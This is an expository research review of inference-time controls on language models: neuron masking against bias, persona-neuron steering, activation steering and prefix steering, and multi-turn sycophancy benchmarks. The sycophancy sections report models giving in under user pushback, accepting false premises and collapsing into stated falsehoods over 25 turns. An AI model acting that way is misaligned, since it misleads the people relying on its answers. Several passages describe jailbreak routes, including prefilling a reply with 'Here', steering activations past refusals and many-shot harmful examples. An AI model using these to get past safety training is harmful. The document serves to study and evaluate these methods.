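A neuron rarely represents just one feature. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the activation patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the first feature completely, but it also zeroes the first number in the other two patterns, which removes a quarter of their squared length.

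A developer can reduce this damage by leaving shared neurons out of the mask. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons by their role in mathematics or programming, then filters out those that also matter for general text. In Qwen3-4B, setting the top 1% of ranked neurons in each layer to zero lowered scores on unrelated tests less with the filter than without it. In attention layers, however, the filter also weakened the intended effect. *RACE* attributes this to the highest-scoring neurons in those layers serving many purposes, so filtering them out leaves few that are specific to mathematics or programming.

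Switching off a fixed set of neurons can also have too little effect when the subject changes. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about people whose names suggested they were white or Black. In one scenario, the model's price estimate depended on whether the name was Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington. Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights, then zeroed the neurons that ranked high for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones.

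When they tested this mask in the context they had used to build it, average bias fell to nearly zero. A mask built on financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. The tests used separate prompts rather than turns of one conversation, but the result supports Nadeem and colleagues' argument more directly than their own example of over-suppression does. If a user moves from a question about a loan to one about a used car, a mask chosen for the loan may lose more than half its effect.

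### Choosing neurons by situation

If the relevant neurons differ between contexts, a developer can store several lists and choose among them. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for personality with a method called IRIS, which uses the five traits of the standard "Big Five" model, such as extraversion, and 30 topics, such as money or relationships.

For each trait and topic, the model answers questions first as a person at one end of the trait (extraverted) and then as a person at the other (introverted). If a neuron is active more often under one prompt by more than 10 percentage points, it goes on the list for that end of the trait on that topic. The lists vary a lot between topics. In a simplified map of the activation patterns, two topics within one trait could be as far apart as two different traits, while related topics lay close together.

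For a new question, IRIS compares the model's activation differences with the stored pattern for each topic $t$ and uses a softmax to turn the similarities into weights $e_t$. It then raises the activations of neurons that support the desired personality:

$$n' = n + \sum_t e_t\,\gamma\,a_{95}\,f(\Delta P)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength, $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's past activations, and $f$ gives more weight to neurons with a large difference $\Delta P$ between the two prompts. IRIS also switches off neurons for the opposite personality if the weight of their topic exceeds 0.10.

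A judge model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each answer expressed the trait. Adding the ratings for the two ends of a trait gives a score from 2 to 10. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an existing benchmark and on SPBench, a new one with questions from all 30 topics:

| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 8.39 | 8.70 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.43 | 9.10 |
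| Activation addition | 8.20 | 7.39 |
| NPTI, the same neurons in every situation | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.27 |

IRIS nearly matches fine-tuning without any training. It scores less than 0.2 points higher than NPTI, so most of the effect comes from changing persona neurons, and choosing them by situation adds little. When five psychology graduates ranked answers from four methods, IRIS had an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.42 for the detailed prompt and 2.62 for NPTI.

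The published formula separates the topics only weakly, which makes the small gain less surprising. Suppose the best match has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 29 topics have 0.4. The softmax gives the best topic a weight of about 0.05 and each of the others about 0.03, so IRIS mixes all the lists almost equally. Even if the best topic matched perfectly and the other 29 had zero similarity, its weight would be only 0.09, which is too low to switch any neurons off. Wei and colleagues compared the weights with a text classifier's choice of topic. The classifier's topic was among the two highest-weighted in 6% to 27% of cases, depending on the trait and benchmark, while random guessing would achieve 7%. For one trait the match was no better than chance, though they regard the accuracy as high.

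IRIS can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The unmodified model solved 78.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Under IRIS, accuracy fell for eight of the ten personalities, and for the least open-minded one it fell to 69.3%. Accuracy on a test of common sense changed by no more than two points for any personality. Some of the loss may reflect the personality itself, since a model steered towards low openness sometimes refuses imaginative tasks, but a developer who wants a reserved maths tutor still gets one that is worse at maths.

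### A mask that follows the conversation

IRIS chooses neurons for each question, but Wei and colleagues tested it on separate questions. *Context-aware Fairness Evaluation and Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025, the preprint of their ACL paper) proposes a four-stage method with a mask whose strength depends on how biased the conversation has become.

A judge model first gives each reply a bias score $S_t$ between 0 and 1, where $t$ is the turn. The main judge is GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the second is Claude.

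The next stage uses integrated gradients to trace the bias to feed-forward neurons. Nadeem and colleagues separate a local part, which comes from the current turn, from a carried-over part, which comes from earlier ones. If the first user message contains a stereotype and the fourth reply repeats it, the carried-over part should be large. They weight each neuron's attributions by these two parts and combine them into one score:

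$$B_u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\iota}\sum_j \tilde a_{\iota j}\,\max_k B_u(\iota, x_j, t_k)$$

For each input $x_j$, the formula keeps only the token $t_k$ with the highest attribution. It then averages over inputs, with more weight where the model gave its answer a high probability ($\tilde a_{\iota j}$), and takes an unweighted average over $M$ paraphrases of the instruction $\iota$.

These two stages don't connect directly, because integrated gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the activations, and $S_t$ is another model's judgment of finished text. Gradients cannot pass back through GPT-3.5's interface or through the random choice of tokens. The attribution therefore has to use a substitute, such as the probability of a biased answer, and the neurons that affect this substitute may not be the ones that affect the judgment. In the appendix, Nadeem and colleagues also rank neurons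 by the absolute value of the attribution. This discards the sign, so the mask can include neurons that reduce bias, the same problem that Martra and colleagues encountered.

A third stage produces the memory score $C_t$, which is meant to show whether bias persists from turn to turn. Nadeem and colleagues describe it as how strongly neurons preserve biased concepts and, in the appendix, as how consistent the activations of bias-related neurons are across turns. But they also define it as the share of texts in which the model has kept its knowledge. A high score is bad under the first description but good under this definition.

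The final stage turns the scores into a gate, which multiplies the activations of the selected neurons:

$$g^{(t)} = \sigma(\alpha S_t + \beta C_t), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1.0 and $\beta$ to 0.8. Most of the masked neurons are in the last 40% of the layers, where they expect carried-over bias to be strongest.

### The gate works backwards as printed

A gate of 1 leaves a neuron alone and a gate of 0 silences it. The printed formula therefore does the opposite of what Nadeem and colleagues intend, because a higher bias score opens the gate further. Reversing it, by taking $1-g$, corrects the direction only:

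| Bias score $S$ | Memory score $C$ | Gate as printed | Gate if reversed | Gate described in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (no masking) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | In between |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Near 0 |

Both versions halve the selected neurons' activations even when there is no bias, although the main argument for a dynamic mask is that it leaves the model unchanged in that case. In the appendix, Nadeem and colleagues describe masking that starts only once the scores pass a threshold, grows with the bias and switches off afterwards. This would fit their argument, but it is a different function from the one in the main text. The appendix also has an equation in which the gate multiplies the output of the whole feed-forward network element by element. Each element is a sum over all the neurons, so this would damp many neurons a little instead of the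 chosen ones.

It is also unclear how far the mask can respond to a live conversation. $S_t$ measures the bias of the reply at turn $t$, so it is available only after the model has written that reply, and a live system could at best use the score of the previous one. The judge also runs only offline, so its scores can't adjust the mask from turn to turn. Nadeem and colleagues compute the masks and thresholds in advance, and the software applies them at run time according to "the dialogue context and memory state".

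### Does dynamic masking reduce bias?

Nadeem and colleagues compared the method with a prompt, an output filter, steering vectors and static pruning on two open-weight chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The main multi-turn test was FairMT-Bench, which has 10,000 conversations designed to draw out bias in six ways. In one category, the user pushes back with negative feedback, and in another, the user tries "jailbreak tips". The conversations are short, with five turns each in one subset of 113 dialogues.

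The results below are the percentage of replies judged biased:

| Task | Mistral: no control | Mistral: static pruning | Mistral: dynamic mask | DeepSeek: no control | DeepSeek: static pruning | DeepSeek: dynamic mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and omitted words | 42.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 10.7 |
| Scattered questions | 57.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| Jailbreak tips | 22.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 25.0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
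| Misinformation | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 45.1 | 39.7 | 19.9 |
| Negative feedback | 67.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 22.3 |
| Fixed format | 35.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Average | 43.8 | 32.6 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 20.5 |

On average, the dynamic mask did best on both models by a wide margin. The other methods averaged between 35.6% and 40.3% on Mistral and between 31.9% and 36.5% on DeepSeek. The largest improvement was under negative feedback on Mistral, where bias fell from 67.0% to 19.1%.

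The dynamic mask sometimes raised bias, although Nadeem and colleagues write that it reduces bias consistently across all the tasks. Mistral's bias rose from 22.5% to 29.4% on jailbreak tips, and DeepSeek's rose from 26.1% to 29.1% on fixed-format replies, a task that produced one of Mistral's biggest improvements. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The mask still had the lowest bias score in nine of the twelve comparisons. A plain prompt had the lowest score on misinformation with Mistral (20.9% against the mask's 27.3%), and static pruning had the lowest in the other two. Pruning was also the only method that never raised bias above the level without any control, though it made almost no difference on jailbreak tips with Mistral.

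The results don't show that the dynamic mask works better because it adapts from turn to turn. Nadeem and colleagues also tested the models on 62 statements from the Political Compass Test, in English and five languages of Pakistan, and counted answers that leaned towards an ideological extreme. Each prompt gets a single reply, so there are no earlier turns to adapt to. The dynamic mask still had the lowest score in every language on both models. It beat static pruning by an average of about 14 points on Mistral and 15 on DeepSeek, compared with about 10 and 9 in the FairMT-Bench conversations. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as a better choice of neurons or a gentler, graded mask.

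The published version adds two benchmarks: BBQ, a multiple-choice test in which stereotypes can lead the model to a wrong or unsupported answer, and F²-Bench, which mixes single questions and conversations. Across one set of six categories from these benchmarks, DeepSeek's bias averages 39.5% without either method, 20.9% with static pruning and 17.4% with the dynamic mask. Static pruning therefore achieves more than four-fifths of the dynamic mask's reduction. It had slightly lower bias than the dynamic mask in one category (18.9% against 19.8%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

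The stronger case for the dynamic mask concerns the quality of the text. Nadeem and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and scored the replies from 0 to 1:

| Version | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Without attribution | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Without the memory probe | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
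| Chosen neurons always at zero | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Setting the neurons to zero permanently made replies shorter, vaguer and more often off-topic, even when the user's message was neutral. This would be expected if the neurons have several functions. Without the memory probe, a fixed mask reduced bias in the early turns, but later the model refused more often and strayed from the topic. The full method is both adaptive and graded, so comparing it with the fixed mask does not isolate the effect of adaptation. A fixed mask at half strength would show whether adaptation matters, but neither the ablations nor the baselines include one.

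Another check compared neurons chosen by attribution with random ones. Silencing 25 chosen neurons reduced the bias measure by 0.439, and silencing more did not reduce it further. Silencing 100 random neurons reduced it by about 0.23. Attribution clearly finds better targets than chance, but since silencing random neurons achieved about half the effect, some of the measured improvement may come from disrupting the model generally rather than from removing bias.

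The measurements also depend on an old judge model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two people annotated 20% of the samples and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 to 0.79 on the FairMT-Bench tasks), and the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the benchmarks' own metrics. But GPT-3.5-Turbo helped both to select the neurons and to score the results, so a mask could do well partly by suppressing whatever that model scores poorly.

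In a smaller trial on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the dynamic mask lowered age bias from 38.3% to 23.4%, gender bias from 33.0% to 26.4% and appearance bias from 31.7% to 22.0%. These relative reductions of 20% to 39% are smaller than the 47% average for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on FairMT-Bench.

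## In what sense are these controls shallow?

Nadeem and colleagues write that inference-time controls "typically act at shallow levels", but they don't define "shallow". The word could mean that a control acts near the output, after the model has done most of its computation. It could mean that a control works mainly through the first few tokens of a reply, which then influence the rest. Or it could mean that a control changes what the model expresses but leaves the underlying disposition in place, so that the old behaviour would return if the control weakened or the situation changed. A control can be shallow in one of these senses and not in the others:

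| Control | Acts near the output? | Works mainly through the first tokens? | Leaves the disposition in place while it is on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | Partly, but later tokens also attend to it | Unclear |
| Output calibration | Yes | Only for short answers | Yes |
| Steering vector | Only if added in the last layers | It can, and this is often enough | Not always |
| Neuron masking | Depends on the layers chosen | Unknown | Partly, in one test |

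### Near the output

Output calibration is shallow in this sense by definition, because it acts only after the last layer. Steering vectors usually act much earlier. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B at one layer at a time. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 of 80, and towards compassion at layer 29. More than 50 layers then process the altered activations before the model produces a token. The mask that Nadeem and colleagues propose acts later, mostly in the last 40% of layers.

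A vector can still be shallow if the developer adds it at the very end. After the last layer, a matrix $W$ turns the activation $h$ into logits, so, leaving out the rescaling,

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv$$

The vector adds the same list of numbers, $Wv$, to the logits at every step, just like the simplest token-by-token calibration.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, show how much a steering vector's effect depends on its layer. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three-quarters of the vector's improvement in accuracy.

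The vector one layer earlier worked differently. Much of its effect came from the feed-forward network in the final layer, and it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" later in the answer. Sinii and colleagues then compared how vectors at different layers changed the final activations. The changes from all layers except the last were similar to each other (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but much less similar to the last layer's change (about 0.21).

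Developers can also spread the steering over many layers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) varied the steering strength across layers in a bell curve, while controlling for the total amount of steering. In six of seven open-weight models, this produced more honest answers than steering a single layer.

### Through the first tokens

This sense of "shallow" comes from research on training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used it to describe safety training that mainly changes the first few output tokens, so the model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. Such training fails easily if something makes the reply start differently.

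In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) forced several chat models to begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of replies counted as successful attacks from 3.8% to 92.8%. A version of this model with extra training against disturbed activations stayed at 0%.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow in this way. The paper proposes training a model to assess the request before it decides, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. So if working through the first tokens is a fault, it is often a fault of ordinary safety training as well as of inference-time controls.

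### Steering only the start of a reply

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could act only once, at the start, as a prompt does. They first worked out when changing one existing token affects an attention head in the same way as adding one token to the prompt.

Suppose that, in an attention head's weighted average of values, the last token of the user's message has weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$, and the extra prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. Steering can replace the extra token if it gives the existing token the weight and value

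$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, suppose the existing token has weight 3 and value 1, and the prompt token has weight 1 and value 5. All other tokens have a total weight of 4 and value 0. With the prompt token, the head's output is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 8 = 1. Without the prompt token, steering the existing token to weight 4 and value 2 gives the same output, (4 × 2) / 8 = 1.

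To do this, the vector must set the token's attention weight and value separately. Zhu and Zhu therefore assume that some direction changes the token's attention score without changing the value the head computes for it. This is a mild assumption, because a head's values have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions don't affect them.

Their other assumptions are more restrictive. The proof covers one head in one layer, holds the other activations fixed, and builds the vector for one query. The same vector also works for later tokens whose queries differ only in directions that don't affect the relevant attention scores. For other tokens, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from those that match. Longer prompts add more constraints, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B the match generally got worse as Zhu and Zhu added prompt tokens or steered more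 tokens. They don't claim that a vector can replace a whole prompt in a whole model.

They then tested the idea on behaviour with a method they call prefix steering. It adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector at the last prompt token, or at five tokens starting there, and then stops. They compared it with steering at every token, using four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

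Steering only the start of a response often kept much of the control of full steering while preserving more of the model's general ability. The formatting tasks show most clearly that this early steering can affect text well beyond the opening words. In those tasks, the model reasons through the problem before it writes the final answer. The steering had stopped long before the final answer began, but it still changed the answer's format.

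However, full steering gave stronger control in several settings. Zhu and Zhu also tuned ordinary vectors at only four strengths, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best strength for full steering may lie between two of these. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on answers in plain text. Models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so the instruction to use plain text had to override that tendency.

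Steering a single token may require a much higher strength than steering many. If all steered tokens receive equal attention, a strength of about 12.8 on one token contributes roughly as much to the attention head as a strength of 0.1 on each of 128 tokens. The resulting behaviour may still differ, because steering at every token also changes the activations that follow.

Zhu and Zhu don't know how the effect persists after the steering stops. The model may keep attending to the altered activations, or the first steered words may lead it to continue in the same way. If the effect comes mostly from the words, a user could undo it by forcing a different opening, as with shallow safety training.

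### How prompts and vectors differ inside the model

To find out which tokens a prompt affects most, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations of the same reply with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction had the strongest effects at punctuation and other sentence markers, and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. In some layers, it had almost no effect except at the first few tokens of the question.

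A constant vector can't imitate this pattern at the layer where the developer adds it. To measure the mismatch, Heyman and Vandeputte divided the difference between the vector's effect and the prompt's effect by the size of the prompt's effect. A perfect imitation scores 0, and no steering scores 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, constant vectors scored above 1 at the steered layer, which is worse than no steering. Their scores fell below 1 in later layers because the model's computation redistributed part of the effect to the tokens where a prompt would act.

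The all-layer version of the trained method came much closer to imitating the prompt. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the prompt more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did. Some formatting instructions were harder to imitate because their effects don't lie along a single direction.

Vectors also differ in how they use attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests. When they froze all the attention scores, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families. The vectors therefore worked mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, rather than which tokens the heads attend to.

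*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studied steering applied directly to attention queries, which works by redirecting attention. This can draw attention away from tokens the model needs for its task, and the problem grows with steering strength. Steering only the prompt may reduce this disruption. In a case study with one concept and one question, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that a vector trained to act only on prompt tokens disturbed attention in Gemma-2-2B less than one applied to the whole text.

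### Can a prompt reproduce a steered state?

Mishra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so they can be listed one by one, while activations can vary continuously. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a much larger space.

This alone doesn't rule out a match, because developers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, which might happen to lead from one of these points to another. To deal with this, the proof takes a steered prompt $s$ and any other prompt $s'$, and measures the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

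$$g(\Theta) = \left\lVert\, r_{s'}(\Theta) - \big(r_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is an activation, $v$ is the steering vector, and a match means $g = 0$. The function $g$ is real-analytic, meaning it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\sin x$ is zero at 0, π, 2π and so on, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being one of these points.

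Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which $g$ isn't zero, so weights drawn at random have probability zero of producing a match for a given pair of prompts. Since the pairs can be listed one by one, the probability that any of them produces a match is also zero. A developer could design a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

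The proof assumes that the model uses smooth activation functions, that its weights started from a continuous random distribution, and that training took a finite number of steps. It also assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use. Suppose a model stores each activation as 2,000 16-bit numbers. It can then represent about $10^{9633}$ different activations, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10000}$ different prompts of 2,000 tokens. With more prompts than activations, the argument from isolated points no longer works. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounding, though a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave the same result as their other experiments.

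Those experiments used three models with at most about 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on normal activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When Mishra and colleagues looked for the nearest prompt instead, they usually found the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

They also tried to imitate steering by filling the prompt with up to 64 examples of a model answering harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the two methods produced similar behaviour in different ways.

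The theorem is therefore about exact internal states. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, which is more than they have shown. Two different prompts also almost surely never produce identical activations, even if they ask for the same thing. The theorem doesn't limit how close a prompt can come to a steered state, so it is compatible with the close imitation that Heyman and Vandeputte achieved.

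The difference in access still matters in practice. The model that completely resisted the "Here" attack, which changes the text, gave way in 91% of cases when Mishra and colleagues steered its activations instead.

### Does the original tendency survive?

All four controls are reversible, so the original disposition returns when a developer removes them. The charge of shallowness is more serious if the disposition also persists while the control is on, appearing in other situations or forms. This happened in at least one case of neuron masking, where a mask that Ma and colleagues built using financial decisions left much of the racial bias in commercial transactions intact.

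Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the vector was still on.

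McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They tuned each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, and counted a recovery when the model explicitly started again and improved. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of about 4,900 answers, and the four smaller models recovered in under 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

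Reading its own off-topic text can make a model start its answer again, even without detecting the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers that had later recovered and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

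The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues had the steered model continue from different beginnings and scored how relevant its text was. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's specific wording or from some internal process that counteracts the steering. Silencing 26 features linked to self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while silencing random features didn't reduce it.

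These results show that a model's tendency to answer the question can survive steering and occasionally overcome it. They are weaker evidence about traits such as dishonesty or bias, because every vector in the study was irrelevant to the question. Fewer than 4% of answers showed explicit recovery, though this count leaves out answers that returned to the subject without saying so. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%, but such an instruction might also make a model resist steering that the developer wants.

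### Does suppressed behaviour return in another form?

In a case study submitted to the online forum LessWrong, Stefan Coetzee, a site-reliability engineer, describes spending months trying to stop a Claude model from being sycophantic. He gave it a list of banned patterns, such as "great question", and used a program to block any reply that contained one. The flattering phrases became rare, but he noticed the model accommodating him in other ways, such as softening its claims. After he added an instruction against this, the model accepted a false premise of his without checking it. Coetzee argues that suppressing one form of sycophancy led to another, which he calls symptom substitution.

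The evidence is very weak: seven lapses that one user noticed, one of which was just a banned word that got through. Coetzee didn't count the subtler lapses before he banned the phrases, so they may have been there all along and become noticeable only once the obvious flattery was gone. The model he was studying also helped write the text, and LessWrong automatically rejected the submission under its rule against such writing.

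*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which Coetzee himself cites, suggests a simpler explanation. It found that agreement and praise correspond to separate directions in a model's activations, and that steering can suppress one without the other. If so, banning praise would leave excessive agreement unchanged. To distinguish this from substitution, a researcher would have to compare the same model with and without the ban. If substitution is occurring, excessive agreement should be more common under the ban. Coetzee proposes a controlled experiment along these lines.

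Better evidence comes from the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, who counted giving in, flattery and overstatement together. The prompt that put accuracy first reduced the total sharply, whereas an instruction that only moved sycophancy from one of these forms to another would hardly have changed it. The prompt also caused coldness, a side effect in the opposite direction from sycophancy. An instruction that targets the behaviour itself can evidently do more than a list of forbidden phrases.

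Steering can even counteract a disposition that comes from the weights, though only while it is applied. Herbster and colleagues extracted an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the fine-tuning had lowered the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two versions of the steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's score. Because the direction was extracted without using the fine-tuned model, the correction did not depend on knowing where the dishonesty came from.

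## What do tests on single answers miss?

Most tests of steering vectors and neuron masks stop after one reply, so Nadeem and colleagues' criticism is largely accurate on this point. Researchers have practical reasons to test this way, but some failures appear only after several exchanges. The best-studied example is sycophancy, which here means only agreeing with the user against the evidence.

### Why researchers use isolated prompts

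Testing a model on isolated prompts takes less processing than testing it over a conversation, where each turn's input contains all the earlier text. If each turn adds 300 tokens, one question takes 300 tokens of input, but the inputs over 25 turns add up to 97,500. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give this extra processing as the reason they limited a benchmark of 25-turn conversations to 100 questions per scenario.

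Single answers are easier to compare and score than conversations. In a single-answer test, a steered model and an unsteered one receive the same input, so any consistent difference between their answers comes from the steering. In a conversation, their first replies differ, so their later inputs differ too. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, and researchers can read the probability of each letter without generating any text. A conversation test needs a user and a judge, and other language models usually fill both roles.

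A single-prompt test leaves out the pressure of a user who keeps objecting and the influence of the model's own earlier replies. It also leaves out references to earlier turns ("you said yourself that..."), which can make an early mistake the premise of a later question. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed 94% of the sycophancy failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded.

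### How long do models hold out?

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In the debate scenario, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user repeats the same message of disagreement without giving a counterargument. In the second scenario, the user asks a question that assumes a stereotype is true, then defends the stereotype. In the third, the user asks a question with a false factual premise, then insists the premise is true.

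GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the expected position. "Turn of Flip" is the number of turns, from 0 to 5, before the model first departs from that position. (The paper defines it as the turn of the first departure, but some averages are below 1, so an immediate departure must count as 0.) "Number of Flip" counts how often the model changes sides.

Hong and colleagues also tried several system prompts. The most successful one in debates had the model reason in the third person, as someone called Andrew. These are the average numbers of turns that some of the models lasted with the default prompt and with the Andrew prompt:

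| Model | Debate: default | Debate: Andrew | Stereotypes: default | Stereotypes: Andrew | False premises: default | False premises: Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 4.02 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 4.56 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 3.87 | 2.36 | 2.60 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.83 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 2.92 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.74 | 2.73 | 3.13 | 2.92 | 3.43 |

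Hong and colleagues report that the Andrew prompt reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8%. This figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which kept to its side for 3.19 more turns out of a possible 5. Stronger models had little room to improve. The prompt also made hardly any difference to most models when the user insisted on a false premise, which is closer to what people usually mean by sycophancy. The debate topics are controversial by design, so a model that changes sides has failed to follow an instruction but hasn't necessarily said anything false.

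Models may fail to challenge some false premises because they don't know the premises are false. To check, Hong and colleagues took premises that a model had failed to challenge and asked it directly whether they were true. Depending on the model, it recognised 51% to 75% of them as false.

In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three smaller models multiple-choice questions and then pushed back one, three or seven times. On difficult academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 29% after one piece of negative feedback and 5% after seven. The questions had ten options, so after seven the model did worse than random guessing. When the model was instructed not to agree with statements just because the user made them, accuracy rose only to 33% after one follow-up and was still 5% after seven.

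### Longer and more inventive pressure

SYCON-Bench follows a script, so the user's messages don't respond to what the model says. In SPINE, another language model plays the user and writes each message in response to the last reply. It has to bring a new argument every time and can choose from 24 tactics, such as appeals to popular opinion or to emotion. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the model collapses, which means that it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Partial concessions don't count. These are the shares of conversations in which four commercial models from 2026 had collapsed:

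| Model | False premises: by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts they checked. The false-premise figures include 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct position even in its first reply.

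These totals show that short tests miss many failures, but they don't show that models become less resistant as a conversation continues. The totals can only rise, since a conversation ends at the first collapse. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing at each turn would have collapsed in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25. With false premises, GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed on 75 questions after five turns. It collapsed on 20 of these (27%) in the next five turns, and on 8 of the remaining 55 (15%) in the five after that. This drop doesn't show that the model became more resistant, because it probably collapsed first on the questions where it was least resistant.

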